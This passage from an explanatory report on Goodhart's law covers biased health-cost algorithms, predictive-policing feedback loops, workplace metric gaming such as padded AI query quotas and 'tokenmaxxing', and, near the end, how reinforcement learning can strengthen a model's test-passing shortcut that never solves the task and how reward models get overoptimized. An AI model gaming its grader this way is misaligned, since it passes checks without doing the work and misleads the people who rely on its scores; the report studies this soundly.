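At a correlation of 0.9 this is nearly half of all options, and at 0.99 it is 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures, which make almost any real metric look dangerous, come from a model in which V has an upper limit and the error follows a power law. V has a different distribution in the earlier heavy-tailed example. There the formula would warn against selecting anything narrower than the top 87 per cent, yet picking the best of 20 designs worked well. The formula is better treated as a reminder that a correlation of 0.9 is less reassuring than it sounds, rather than as a limit to apply.

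Their simulation of a recommendation system shows that maximising a metric can fail badly even when the metric correlates strongly with the true goal. The metric, M, understated how strongly the content a user had already seen would shape that user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, M had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, V, but the setting with the highest M achieved less than 2 per cent of the best available V. The researchers built the example themselves and don't offer it as strong evidence about real platforms.

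Designers also often rely on a chain of correlations. If clicks have a correlation of 0.7 with return visits, and return visits have the same correlation with satisfaction, clicks and satisfaction could still be uncorrelated. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of basketball, where height and coordination each correlate with skill, but taller people tend to be less coordinated.

Past data are also limited, because a team that has scored and followed up 100 options knows almost nothing about the kind that turns up once in 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that results from a finite set of options can't guarantee that V will keep rising in a larger search, and they advise against extending a rising curve beyond the number of options tested. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong effect is the plausible default for general-purpose AI systems,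 because nobody can characterise the gap between such a system's objective and what its developers want. They also want a limit on how far developers optimise these systems, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

The breaking point is hard to locate, but ignorance about the gap doesn't make the worst case the most likely one. The little evidence available suggests milder outcomes. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two openly available reward models, which are trained to predict what people prefer, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and they think the errors probably depend on V. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on public sets of 32 answers per question, where they could check which answers were correct. Downturns were rare and occurred only in code generation.

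Gui and colleagues also tested a way to find where a measure starts to fail within the range of the data. They used half of the questions to check how often the top-ranked answers were correct. If those answers were correct less often than average, they capped the number of answers to compare, then tested the cap on the other half of the questions. The check reliably predicted where a cap would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well. In this data, at least, measures that ranked answers well overall seldom did badly on the top-ranked ones.

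## What goes wrong when the data record something other than the need?

A measure can rank people well overall and still underestimate the needs of a whole group. Most of the errors in the previous section came from chance. In health care, policing and tax collection, errors often depend on who people are or where they live, because that affects what gets into the records. These errors can occur without anyone gaming the measure, and collecting more of the same records does not correct them.

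### Predicting costs to find the sickest patients

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need the help most. One widely used algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care in the next year from the current year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use the patient's race. The algorithm therefore predicted cost, M, instead of the need, V, that the health systems wanted to find.

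*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with equal scores.

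To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a correction by replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illness during the year the algorithm was predicting, which nobody could have known in advance, so it shows the size of the gap better than what a new algorithm could achieve.

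### Why cost looked like a good choice

Predicting cost was reasonable because the programmes were partly meant to save money, sicker people cost more on average, and insurers already had the data. It was also normal practice. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs.

By that standard the algorithm treated both groups alike. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who looked for racial bias by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found very little.

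But costs measure the care people receive, and Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients. Their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care that research has linked to poverty or race, such as transport, child care, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

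Suppose two patients have identical illnesses, and one will cost $10,000 next year while the other, who finds it harder to get to a clinic, will cost $8,200. An algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would still rank the second patient lower, so better predictions can't remove this error. Extra data could even make it worse. Distance from a clinic, for example, might improve predictions of cost by lowering the scores of people who live far away. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to study how the choice of such predictors matters when the target is biased.

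*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional check of construct validity. That is probably true of a check on whether cost measures the use of care. But cost would have failed a check on whether it measures need, carried out separately for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues made essentially this check.

### What happened when the target changed

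The researchers then built three algorithms with the same data and method but different targets. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3 per cent. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
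| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected, although neither algorithm used race. The new group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. A health system that mainly wanted to find expensive patients might still prefer the cost-based algorithm, so the choice depends on what the programme is for.

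Human review did little to correct the original scores. Doctors helped decide who joined, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. But the count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for need. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so even the better target could underestimate need among those with the least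 access to care.

### Newer tools for care and tax audits

Seven years later, care programmes still commonly rely on predictions of cost or hospital use. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, describe this as typical for Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. They also question whether programmes should look for the highest-risk patients. A comatose patient on a ventilator will cost a great deal but can gain little from a care coordinator, whereas someone who has just started insulin might avoid a crisis with a little help.

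The study covered 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their predicted risk of needing emergency or hospital care, and another switched to ranking them by how much the programme would probably reduce that risk. The top thirds of the two rankings had only 20.4 per cent of patients in common. After the switch, the second group's patients had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the expected rate of about 188.

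That is a very large effect for a change in the order of a list, especially since fewer than a third of the patients took part in the programme. Those who did had 208 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months. If the new ranking helped nobody else, their reduction would account for only about 64 of the 92 fewer visits overall. The rest could be due to chance or some other difference between the clinics, which were not randomly assigned. All but one of the researchers work for the company that runs the programme. Their target still counts visits, so it could miss people who are ill but don't seek care.

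Other researchers try to detect bad targets before anyone uses them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the health-cost problem. With only 1,024 patient records, the method could identify which of three available targets produced the least bias. It can find a better target only if someone has already recorded one.

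The problem also occurs outside health care, in American tax audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate that the tax authority audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, even though it doesn't know their race. Among people who claim a tax credit for low earners, the gap comes largely from a decision to prioritize wrongly claimed credits over other kinds of underpayment. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that targeting all underreported tax, with the same number of audits in this group, would reduce the Black share and uncover more underpayment. Each audit would cost more, because more of them would involve business income. Overclaimed credits are only part of the problem the authority wants to solve, and the decision to focus on them affected who was audited.

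### Two districts with equal crime

In these examples, the records were already misleading when the algorithm received them. A system can also help produce the records it learns from, so its mistakes may never show up in them.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and a police patrol would record one crime a day in either. By chance, past records show 11 crimes in district A and 10 in district B. Each morning the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and they record only what the patrol finds.

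| Time | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| After 1 day | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| After 30 days | 41 | 10 | 80% |
| After 365 days | 376 | 10 | 97% |

Every crime in the table really happened. The records are wrong about where crime is more common because nobody has looked in district B.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a less extreme rule. One officer visits one district each day, and the chance of visiting a district equals its share of the recorded crime. If the officer finds a crime there, that district's share grows.

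When both districts have equal crime, the split of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on luck and on the police's initial records. If they started with 20 recorded crimes in A and 10 in B, A would get two thirds of the patrols on average. This rule therefore tends to preserve an old bias without making it worse.

The outcome is more extreme when crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other, the second district ends up with all the patrols, although a split in proportion to crime would give it 52 per cent. Each visit there is slightly more likely to add a crime to the record, and each added crime makes the next visit slightly more likely to be there.

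This shift can take a very long time, though. By a rough calculation with the same model, if both districts start with 10 recorded crimes, the second reaches two thirds of the patrols only after about 280,000 visits. It happens much faster when the gap is wider and each visit finds more crime. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation based on estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, in which old records also gradually disappeared. A proportional split would have sent 56.7 per cent of patrols to the busier area, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending them all there.

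Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop, because a resident can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, suppose reports match the true rates and the police give them the same weight as crimes found on patrol. The paper's formula then gives the second district 53.6 per cent of patrols, close to the correct 52.4. This result depends on accurate reports. Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, commercial software that predicts which small areas have the highest risk of crime, and found it prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes in its data.

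### Correcting for where the patrols went

Their correction discards some of the crimes that officers find, with a larger share discarded in places that officers visit often. Suppose the police make 90 visits to district A and 10 to district B, and find one crime on each visit. The raw records show nine times as much crime in A. If the police ignore 90 per cent of the crimes found in A and 10 per cent of those found in B, they keep nine from each district, which correctly shows that the districts are equal. Reports from the public don't depend on patrols, so the police should not discard them in this way.

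In the simulations, this adjustment brought the patrols close to the correct split, though PredPol's predictions still varied a good deal. It changes only the data fed into the software, so a police force could use it without access to the program's inner workings.

It can't help the police in the table, who never visit district B and so record no new crimes there. Patrols have to visit every district some of the time, with a known probability, just as a multi-armed bandit algorithm has to keep testing designs that look worse.

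The correction also assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. If they stop and search people more readily in A than in B, the adjusted records will still show too much crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their solution might not work if the records are inaccurate. Their model also keeps crime rates fixed, so it doesn't account for patrols deterring crime.

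### Evidence from real patrols

Patrols seem to deter some crimes. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studies an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that changed which crimes it used in PredPol in 2019. The software kept calculating the old list of target areas after officers stopped receiving it, so Jabri could compare areas of similar risk with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. Jabri found weaker evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents.

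The loop can therefore run in either direction. If patrols prevent burglaries, recorded burglary falls where they go, and the software becomes less likely to send them back. If they mostly record offences that nobody would otherwise have reported, recorded crime rises and the software sends more patrols. This jurisdiction did not give PredPol data on traffic incidents, so those incidents could not have driven a loop there. Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, the disparity widened because arrests of white people fell.

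The main evidence against a racial effect of predictive policing is a randomised trial in Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared days when an algorithm chose officers' target areas with days when human analysts chose them. The ethnic mix of those arrested did not differ significantly. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas, but these areas had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

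The trial used burglaries and car crimes, which victims usually report, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for software that uses arrests or offences where officers have more discretion. The trial also can't show whether the analysts' choices were fair to begin with. The two methods alternated from day to day and any crimes officers found entered the same records, so the trial is a poor test of a feedback loop that builds up over years. Two of the researchers had worked on an earlier study of the software's effect on crime, and R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several of that study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

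Simpler methods can create feedback loops too. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols under PredPol and under ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. Both concentrated patrols over time. PredPol was generally more accurate and had the smaller racial gap in most of the settings tested, but the researchers warn that its bias grew faster and might be worse in the long run. In some settings, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and the data.

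### Why a better target would not fix the patrol data

The hospital needed to predict something other than cost. Choosing some patients at random would not have helped, because the bills would still have shown less spending on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses. The police in the two-district example already had a suitable target, the amount of crime in each place. But their records depended on their own earlier decisions about where to go, so they needed data from places the system would not have chosen, or an adjustment for how often they went to each place.

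Fixing one fault can introduce the other. A police force might ignore the crimes its officers find and use only victims' reports, because these depend much less on where it sends patrols. But Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by other researchers, in which victims in some districts were less likely to report crimes. The software predicted fewer hot spots there, whatever the actual level of crime, much as the health algorithm had underestimated the needs of patients who received less care. A survey asking randomly chosen residents about crimes they had suffered, reported or not, would avoid much of this bias. It would take longer than counting reports, and it would miss offences such as drug dealing, which often have no direct victim.

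## How do people change their behaviour when a measure is applied to them?

Employees usually know what their employer measures and can respond to it, whereas the patients in the health-cost study did nothing to cause their low scores, and most had probably never heard of the algorithm. Some employees fake their results. A measure can also distort honest work, because employees who spend more time on what is measured have less time for the rest of their job.

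### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how a measure can change people's behaviour even when nobody cheats. In its model, an employer wants several things done and an employee divides effort among them. If the employer can measure only some of the tasks, rewarding those more strongly can lead the employee to put less effort into the others.

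Suppose a salesperson spends *a* hours a day selling and *b* hours helping existing customers. The firm measures only selling, so M = a. It wants a lasting business, which needs both, so V = a × b. The salesperson gets satisfaction worth 6 points from each hour of either task, and the firm adds a bonus of *p* points for each hour of selling. Work is also tiring, and each extra hour costs more than the last:

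Salesperson's payoff = (6 + p) × a + 6 × b − (a² + b² + ab)/2

The table shows the hours that give the salesperson the highest payoff at each level of bonus. All the figures are invented.

| Bonus (p) | Hours selling (M) | Hours helping customers | Length of day | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The smallest bonus does some good, because the firm gains two hours of selling and loses only one hour of help. Doubling the bonus cancels the gain. With the largest bonus, the salesperson works a 12-hour day and ignores existing customers. Nobody has cheated and the measure is perfectly accurate, but a manager who saw only M would think the last row was the best.

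The bonus reduces helping because of the *ab* term, which means that an hour of selling makes an hour of helping more tiring. Without that term, the bonus would add hours of selling and take none from helping. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the opposite extreme, in which the employee cares only about the total amount of work and not how it is divided. Even a tiny bonus then moves all the effort to the measured task. If the business is worthless without the other task, the firm does best to pay no bonus. The model can therefore explain why firms pay "fixed wages even when good, objective output measures are available", as Holmstrom and Milgrom put it. It also suggests giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people.

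### Two hundred questions a month

Employees can raise a metric through actions that do not serve the intended outcome, which is called gaming. Managers seldom know how much gaming occurs because they see the count but not the work behind it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined both at a large medical-device company in China.

In March 2025 the company gave its sales, research, technical and administrative staff an AI assistant that could search its internal documents and customer records. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. But only 14.8 per cent of employees tried it in the first month. The company then required all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short got a warning the first time and, after that, faced a fine of 200 yuan,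 about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

The requirement brought in new users. By the end of April, 46 per cent of employees had used the assistant at least once. The rule began everywhere at the same time, so there was no comparison group, but it is hard to think of anything else that would have tripled the number of users in a month. By the end of June, after three months of the rule, 59.1 per cent of employees had used the assistant, and the rest had still not sent a single query.

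Those who did use the assistant mostly aimed for the target number of queries. In a typical month, 12 per cent of active users sent exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. They also tended to leave their queries until late in the month, with each of the early workdays accounting for about 3 per cent of the total and each of the last few for 7 or 8 per cent.

Gong and colleagues had a language model judge whether each query was related to the employee's job. Its judgements agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000 queries. Under the 200-query rule, 31 per cent of queries were off-task or exact repeats of that person's earlier queries that month. Some of the repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer. But the count misses slightly reworded repeats and plausible questions whose answers nobody read.

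### What disappeared when the target fell

In July the company lowered the target to 100 queries because branches reported that employees found 200 time-consuming and hard to complete. Headquarters had not looked at the queries before making the change.

The way it announced the change created something close to an experiment. Headquarters sent a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated it as binding while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of the lower target as:

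Effect = (change in branches that switched) − (change over the same months in branches still at 200)

The number of queries fell by about 29 per employee per month, or 30 per cent of the average. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26 of the 29, and the remaining three were too few to distinguish from chance.

The table compares use under the two targets. These are simple descriptions of active users, not estimates of the effect.

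| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped exactly at the target | 12% | 11% |
| Went more than 10% over the target | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

People still aimed for the target, but more of them kept using the assistant after reaching it, which suggests that they had a reason to use it beyond meeting the target.

The small average change in work-related queries combines two larger changes in opposite directions. Employees who had been sending close to 200 queries cut about 20 work-related queries a month, along with 39 repeated or off-task ones. Everyone else sent about 14 more work-related queries. Some of the 20 were probably filler too, since a question about a real product can be as pointless as a repeat, but some may have been useful. The estimate for all employees is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval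 from 14 fewer work-related queries to 7 more. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own trend, low-quality queries accounted for 73 per cent of the overall fall in queries instead of 90.

The company had individual sales figures for just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. Their monthly sales rose by 7 per cent after the target fell, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 14 per cent. In the same data, each extra repeated or off-task query was associated with sales about 0.025 per cent lower, so the 28 fewer that salespeople sent each month would account for a gain of only 0.7 per cent. This estimate is rough because it relies on correlations, but it suggests that the drop in these queries was not the main cause of the rise. Salespeople may have gained more from escaping the rush at the end of the month, when they might otherwise have been closing deals, or something else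 may have changed in the branches that switched.

The method assumes that, without the lower target, the branches that switched would have followed the same trend as the rest. Decent evidence supports this. The two groups had similar staff, their use and sales moved together before the switch, and the results for total queries, low-quality queries and sales were far larger than those from 1,000 random reshufflings of the switching dates. But local personnel teams determined when employees heard about the new target, and branches whose teams passed on the news promptly may also be better run in ways the records don't capture.

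The study shows that 100 was better than 200 for this company, at least after three months at 200. It can't show whether 50 would have been even better, or whether as many people would have tried the assistant if the company had started at 100.

### Leaderboards with no finishing line

In 2026, American technology companies counted the tokens their staff used. Tokens are the small chunks of text, each about four characters long, that a language model processes. Staff who used more tokens just to raise their count were said to be "tokenmaxxing".

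An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which ranked the company's top 250 users by AI token use and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The top user's 281 billion tokens, roughly 400 times the average for Meta's 85,000 employees, could have cost the company over $1.4 million.

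People who are required to make 200 queries can stop at 200, but people who are ranked by use can always gain by using a bit more, so the waste has no natural limit. High use isn't always wasteful. Meta's chief technology officer said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. On the leaderboard, that engineer looked the same as someone who had left an agent running overnight.

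Claudeonomics came down two days after the press reported on it. Its maker blamed data leaking outside the company, not gaming. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were all capping employees' use of AI. In September, Meta told engineers that token counts and AI adoption dashboards would play no part in their evaluations (Pearl, 2026, *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*). *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准* (龙), a Chinese report on the same memo, says managers were instead to consider the quality of an engineer's output, the speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. A manager's judgement of these is less precise than a token count, but closer to measuring the right thing.

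Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Amazon employees gave AI agents meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank. Amazon closed it in May, saying it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media, a technology news site, that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. One had cheated after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

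Amazon has kept measuring its developers' use of AI. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) describes a target for more than 80 per cent of developers to use AI every week, and a new measure, "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. The new measure is closer to what Amazon wants, but it depends on how someone judges whether code is useful.

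In October Amazon published a memo to its engineers, which Terkowitz (2026), a senior engineer there, introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that turning them into targets would raise costs. It also defends them, saying they have so far correlated well with the results that matter. That may be true, but the memo gives no figures, and Goodhart's law suggests that the correlation could weaken once careers depend on the count. The memo's practical advice is better. It suggests that managers ask the lightest users why AI isn't helping them, and check whether the heaviest users are delivering more.

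All of this evidence comes from company statements and staff who talked to reporters, so it shows that gaming happened but not how common it was. The Chinese study gives a better idea of how common it was, and even there most of the queries were about the employee's work.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

English hospitals faced much harsher targets, under a regime that became known as "targets and terror". From about 2000 the government set maximum waits for operations, outpatient appointments and emergency care. It published each hospital's results, and managers whose hospitals did badly could lose their jobs.

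In 2006 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, two scholars of public services, set out evidence that hospitals were gaming their targets. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department because the four-hour target counted waiting time only from when they came in. In 2001 government auditors found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. The worst case was Bristol Eye Hospital, which met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. An estimated 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

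But waiting times also fell. Economist Carol Propper and her colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but not the same targets. In 2008 they found that the share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six, nine or twelve months fell in England relative to Scotland. In 2010 they reported no sign that English hospitals had achieved this by neglecting other care or sending patients home in worse health. Hospitals supplied the waiting-time data themselves, but the national list held about a million people, so tampering on the scale the auditors found could hardly explain the fall.

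Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the four-hour limit in emergency departments. They found a spike in patients leaving just before the limit, and hospitals admitted more of these patients to wards, sometimes perhaps only to meet it. Yet the patients affected waited about 20 minutes less, and deaths among them fell by about 14 per cent, so hurrying seems to have been good for them. A spike at a target shows that people are responding to the target, but it isn't enough to prove that they are gaming it.

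These findings are compatible, because a national average can improve while one clinic does serious harm, and 25 people in Bristol are far too few to noticeably affect a comparison of two countries. The targets probably did more good than harm overall, but the people they harmed were not necessarily the ones who benefited.

### Forgetting that the metric is a proxy

Someone who sends the same query 50 times knows that doing so is useless. Other people sincerely come to treat the metric as the goal, which accounting researchers call surrogation. Suppose a manager's job is to keep customers satisfied, and the company measures this with a survey. A manager who does this will choose a project that raises the survey score over one that would please customers more, and will believe that raising the score was the job.

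Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as the aim it represents, in an experiment published in 2012. Participants took the role of managers carrying out a company's strategy. Those whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim were more likely to surrogate than those whose pay depended on several. In a second paper, published in 2013, the same researchers found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy.

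Using several measures helps here for a different reason than in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where a second measure protects a neglected task only if it captures work on that task. In the experiment, all the measures concerned the same aim, and having more than one perhaps reminded people that none of them was the aim itself. Amazon's memo may help in the same way, by telling engineers outright that the usage counts are flawed. The experiment's participants were only playing managers, so it can't show how strong the habit becomes after years of monthly reports. Stricter checks for cheating would not prevent this habit, because people who surrogate aren't trying to deceive anyone.

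### What makes a target useful?

English hospitals improved under severe pressure to meet a waiting-time target, while a fine of 2 per cent of a month's pay was enough to fill a Chinese company's logs with junk queries to an AI assistant. The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. A shorter wait is part of what a patient wants, so a hospital that met its target honestly had already done some good, whereas a query is worth nothing unless somebody uses the answer. The two cases differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

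It also matters whether faking a result is easier than achieving it. A designer can check this in advance by imagining how somebody in a hurry would meet the target on the last day of the month. At the medical-device company, that meant pasting in an old question, which takes seconds. A hospital with a patient close to the maximum wait usually has to treat that patient. Staff could alter the waiting list instead, and Campbell's law suggests that the temptation to do so grows with the stakes, but several people would have to keep quiet and the patient would still be waiting.

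Even a target that is hard to fake can be too strong, as it was for the salesperson who stopped helping customers. The right strength depends on how much the unmeasured work matters. The metric can't show that, but people who do the work often have some idea. The medical-device company learned from its branches' complaints that 200 queries was too many, and staff at the Bristol clinic could probably have predicted which appointments would be cancelled to make room for new patients.

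## How do AI systems respond to the score they are trained or graded on?

The employees who pasted old questions into an AI assistant to reach 200 queries knew they were gaming the target. An AI system can learn to game its score without being aware of it, because training reinforces tricks that score well just as it reinforces good work. Some recent models also reason about what their grader will reward, which is a separate problem and harder to detect.

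### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that tests code, or another AI model. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes this as selection. A training loop can carry the copies of a model that earned a reward into the next round and drop the rest. The selection depends on how often each action earns a reward, no matter which grader gives it or why.

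Suppose a model doing a coding task passes the tests 30 per cent of the time with honest work and 90 per cent of the time with a shortcut that never solves the task. At first it takes the shortcut in 2 per cent of attempts. After each round, the developers train it to imitate the attempts that passed, which triples the odds of a shortcut (0.9 / 0.3 = 3).

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass (M) | Tasks really solved (V) |
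|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 31% | 29% |
| 1 | 6% | 33% | 28% |
| 3 | 36% | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% | 5% |

The figures are invented, and in practice the model's honest work would probably improve as well. Like the bandit algorithm in Battleship Numberline, the training loop favours whatever scores best, even if the model has no goal of scoring well and no concept of a test.

Reinforcement learning could not have strengthened the shortcut if the model had never taken it. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning works partly by selecting among strategies in the model's earlier training data, and that this selection can matter more than improving any one strategy. The earlier training data may therefore affect which shortcuts a model can take.

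Maier and colleagues argue that the common textbook description of reinforcement learning, as producing an agent whose goal is to maximise its reward, is almost never strictly true, because training uses limited data, a limited model and limited computing power. A model may learn a habit that merely coincided with reward during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

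*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside a model that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence through selection. Two such patterns could be "run to the right" and "work out what the grader checks, then do that". Both can earn high scores, so you can't tell from the scores alone which one a model has learned.

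### The curve that rises and then falls

Many developers train language models with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer and serves as a proxy for real preferences. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of optimizing a language model increasingly strongly for a high score on this proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

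The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the model's original one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. The gain in gold score followed this formula:

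Gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's faults slow and then reverse that rise. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers compared (n) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

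Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. A slightly different formula, d × (α − β × log d), fitted the reinforcement learning results better. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000. This is a much stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data.

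If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, as in the example of 1,000 designs, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. Because the gold score fell, the errors must have had some other form, or another variety of Goodhart's law must have contributed.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score and reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. Penalizing movement away from the original model helped no more than stopping early, though the researchers suspected this result depended on the training settings.

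### What later work added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. The formula from the original reinforcement-learning experiments still fitted well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization, because the preference data are still an imperfect record of what people want. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers didn't prevent it either.

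The 2022 experiments left open exactly how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer. With C comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log C and K)

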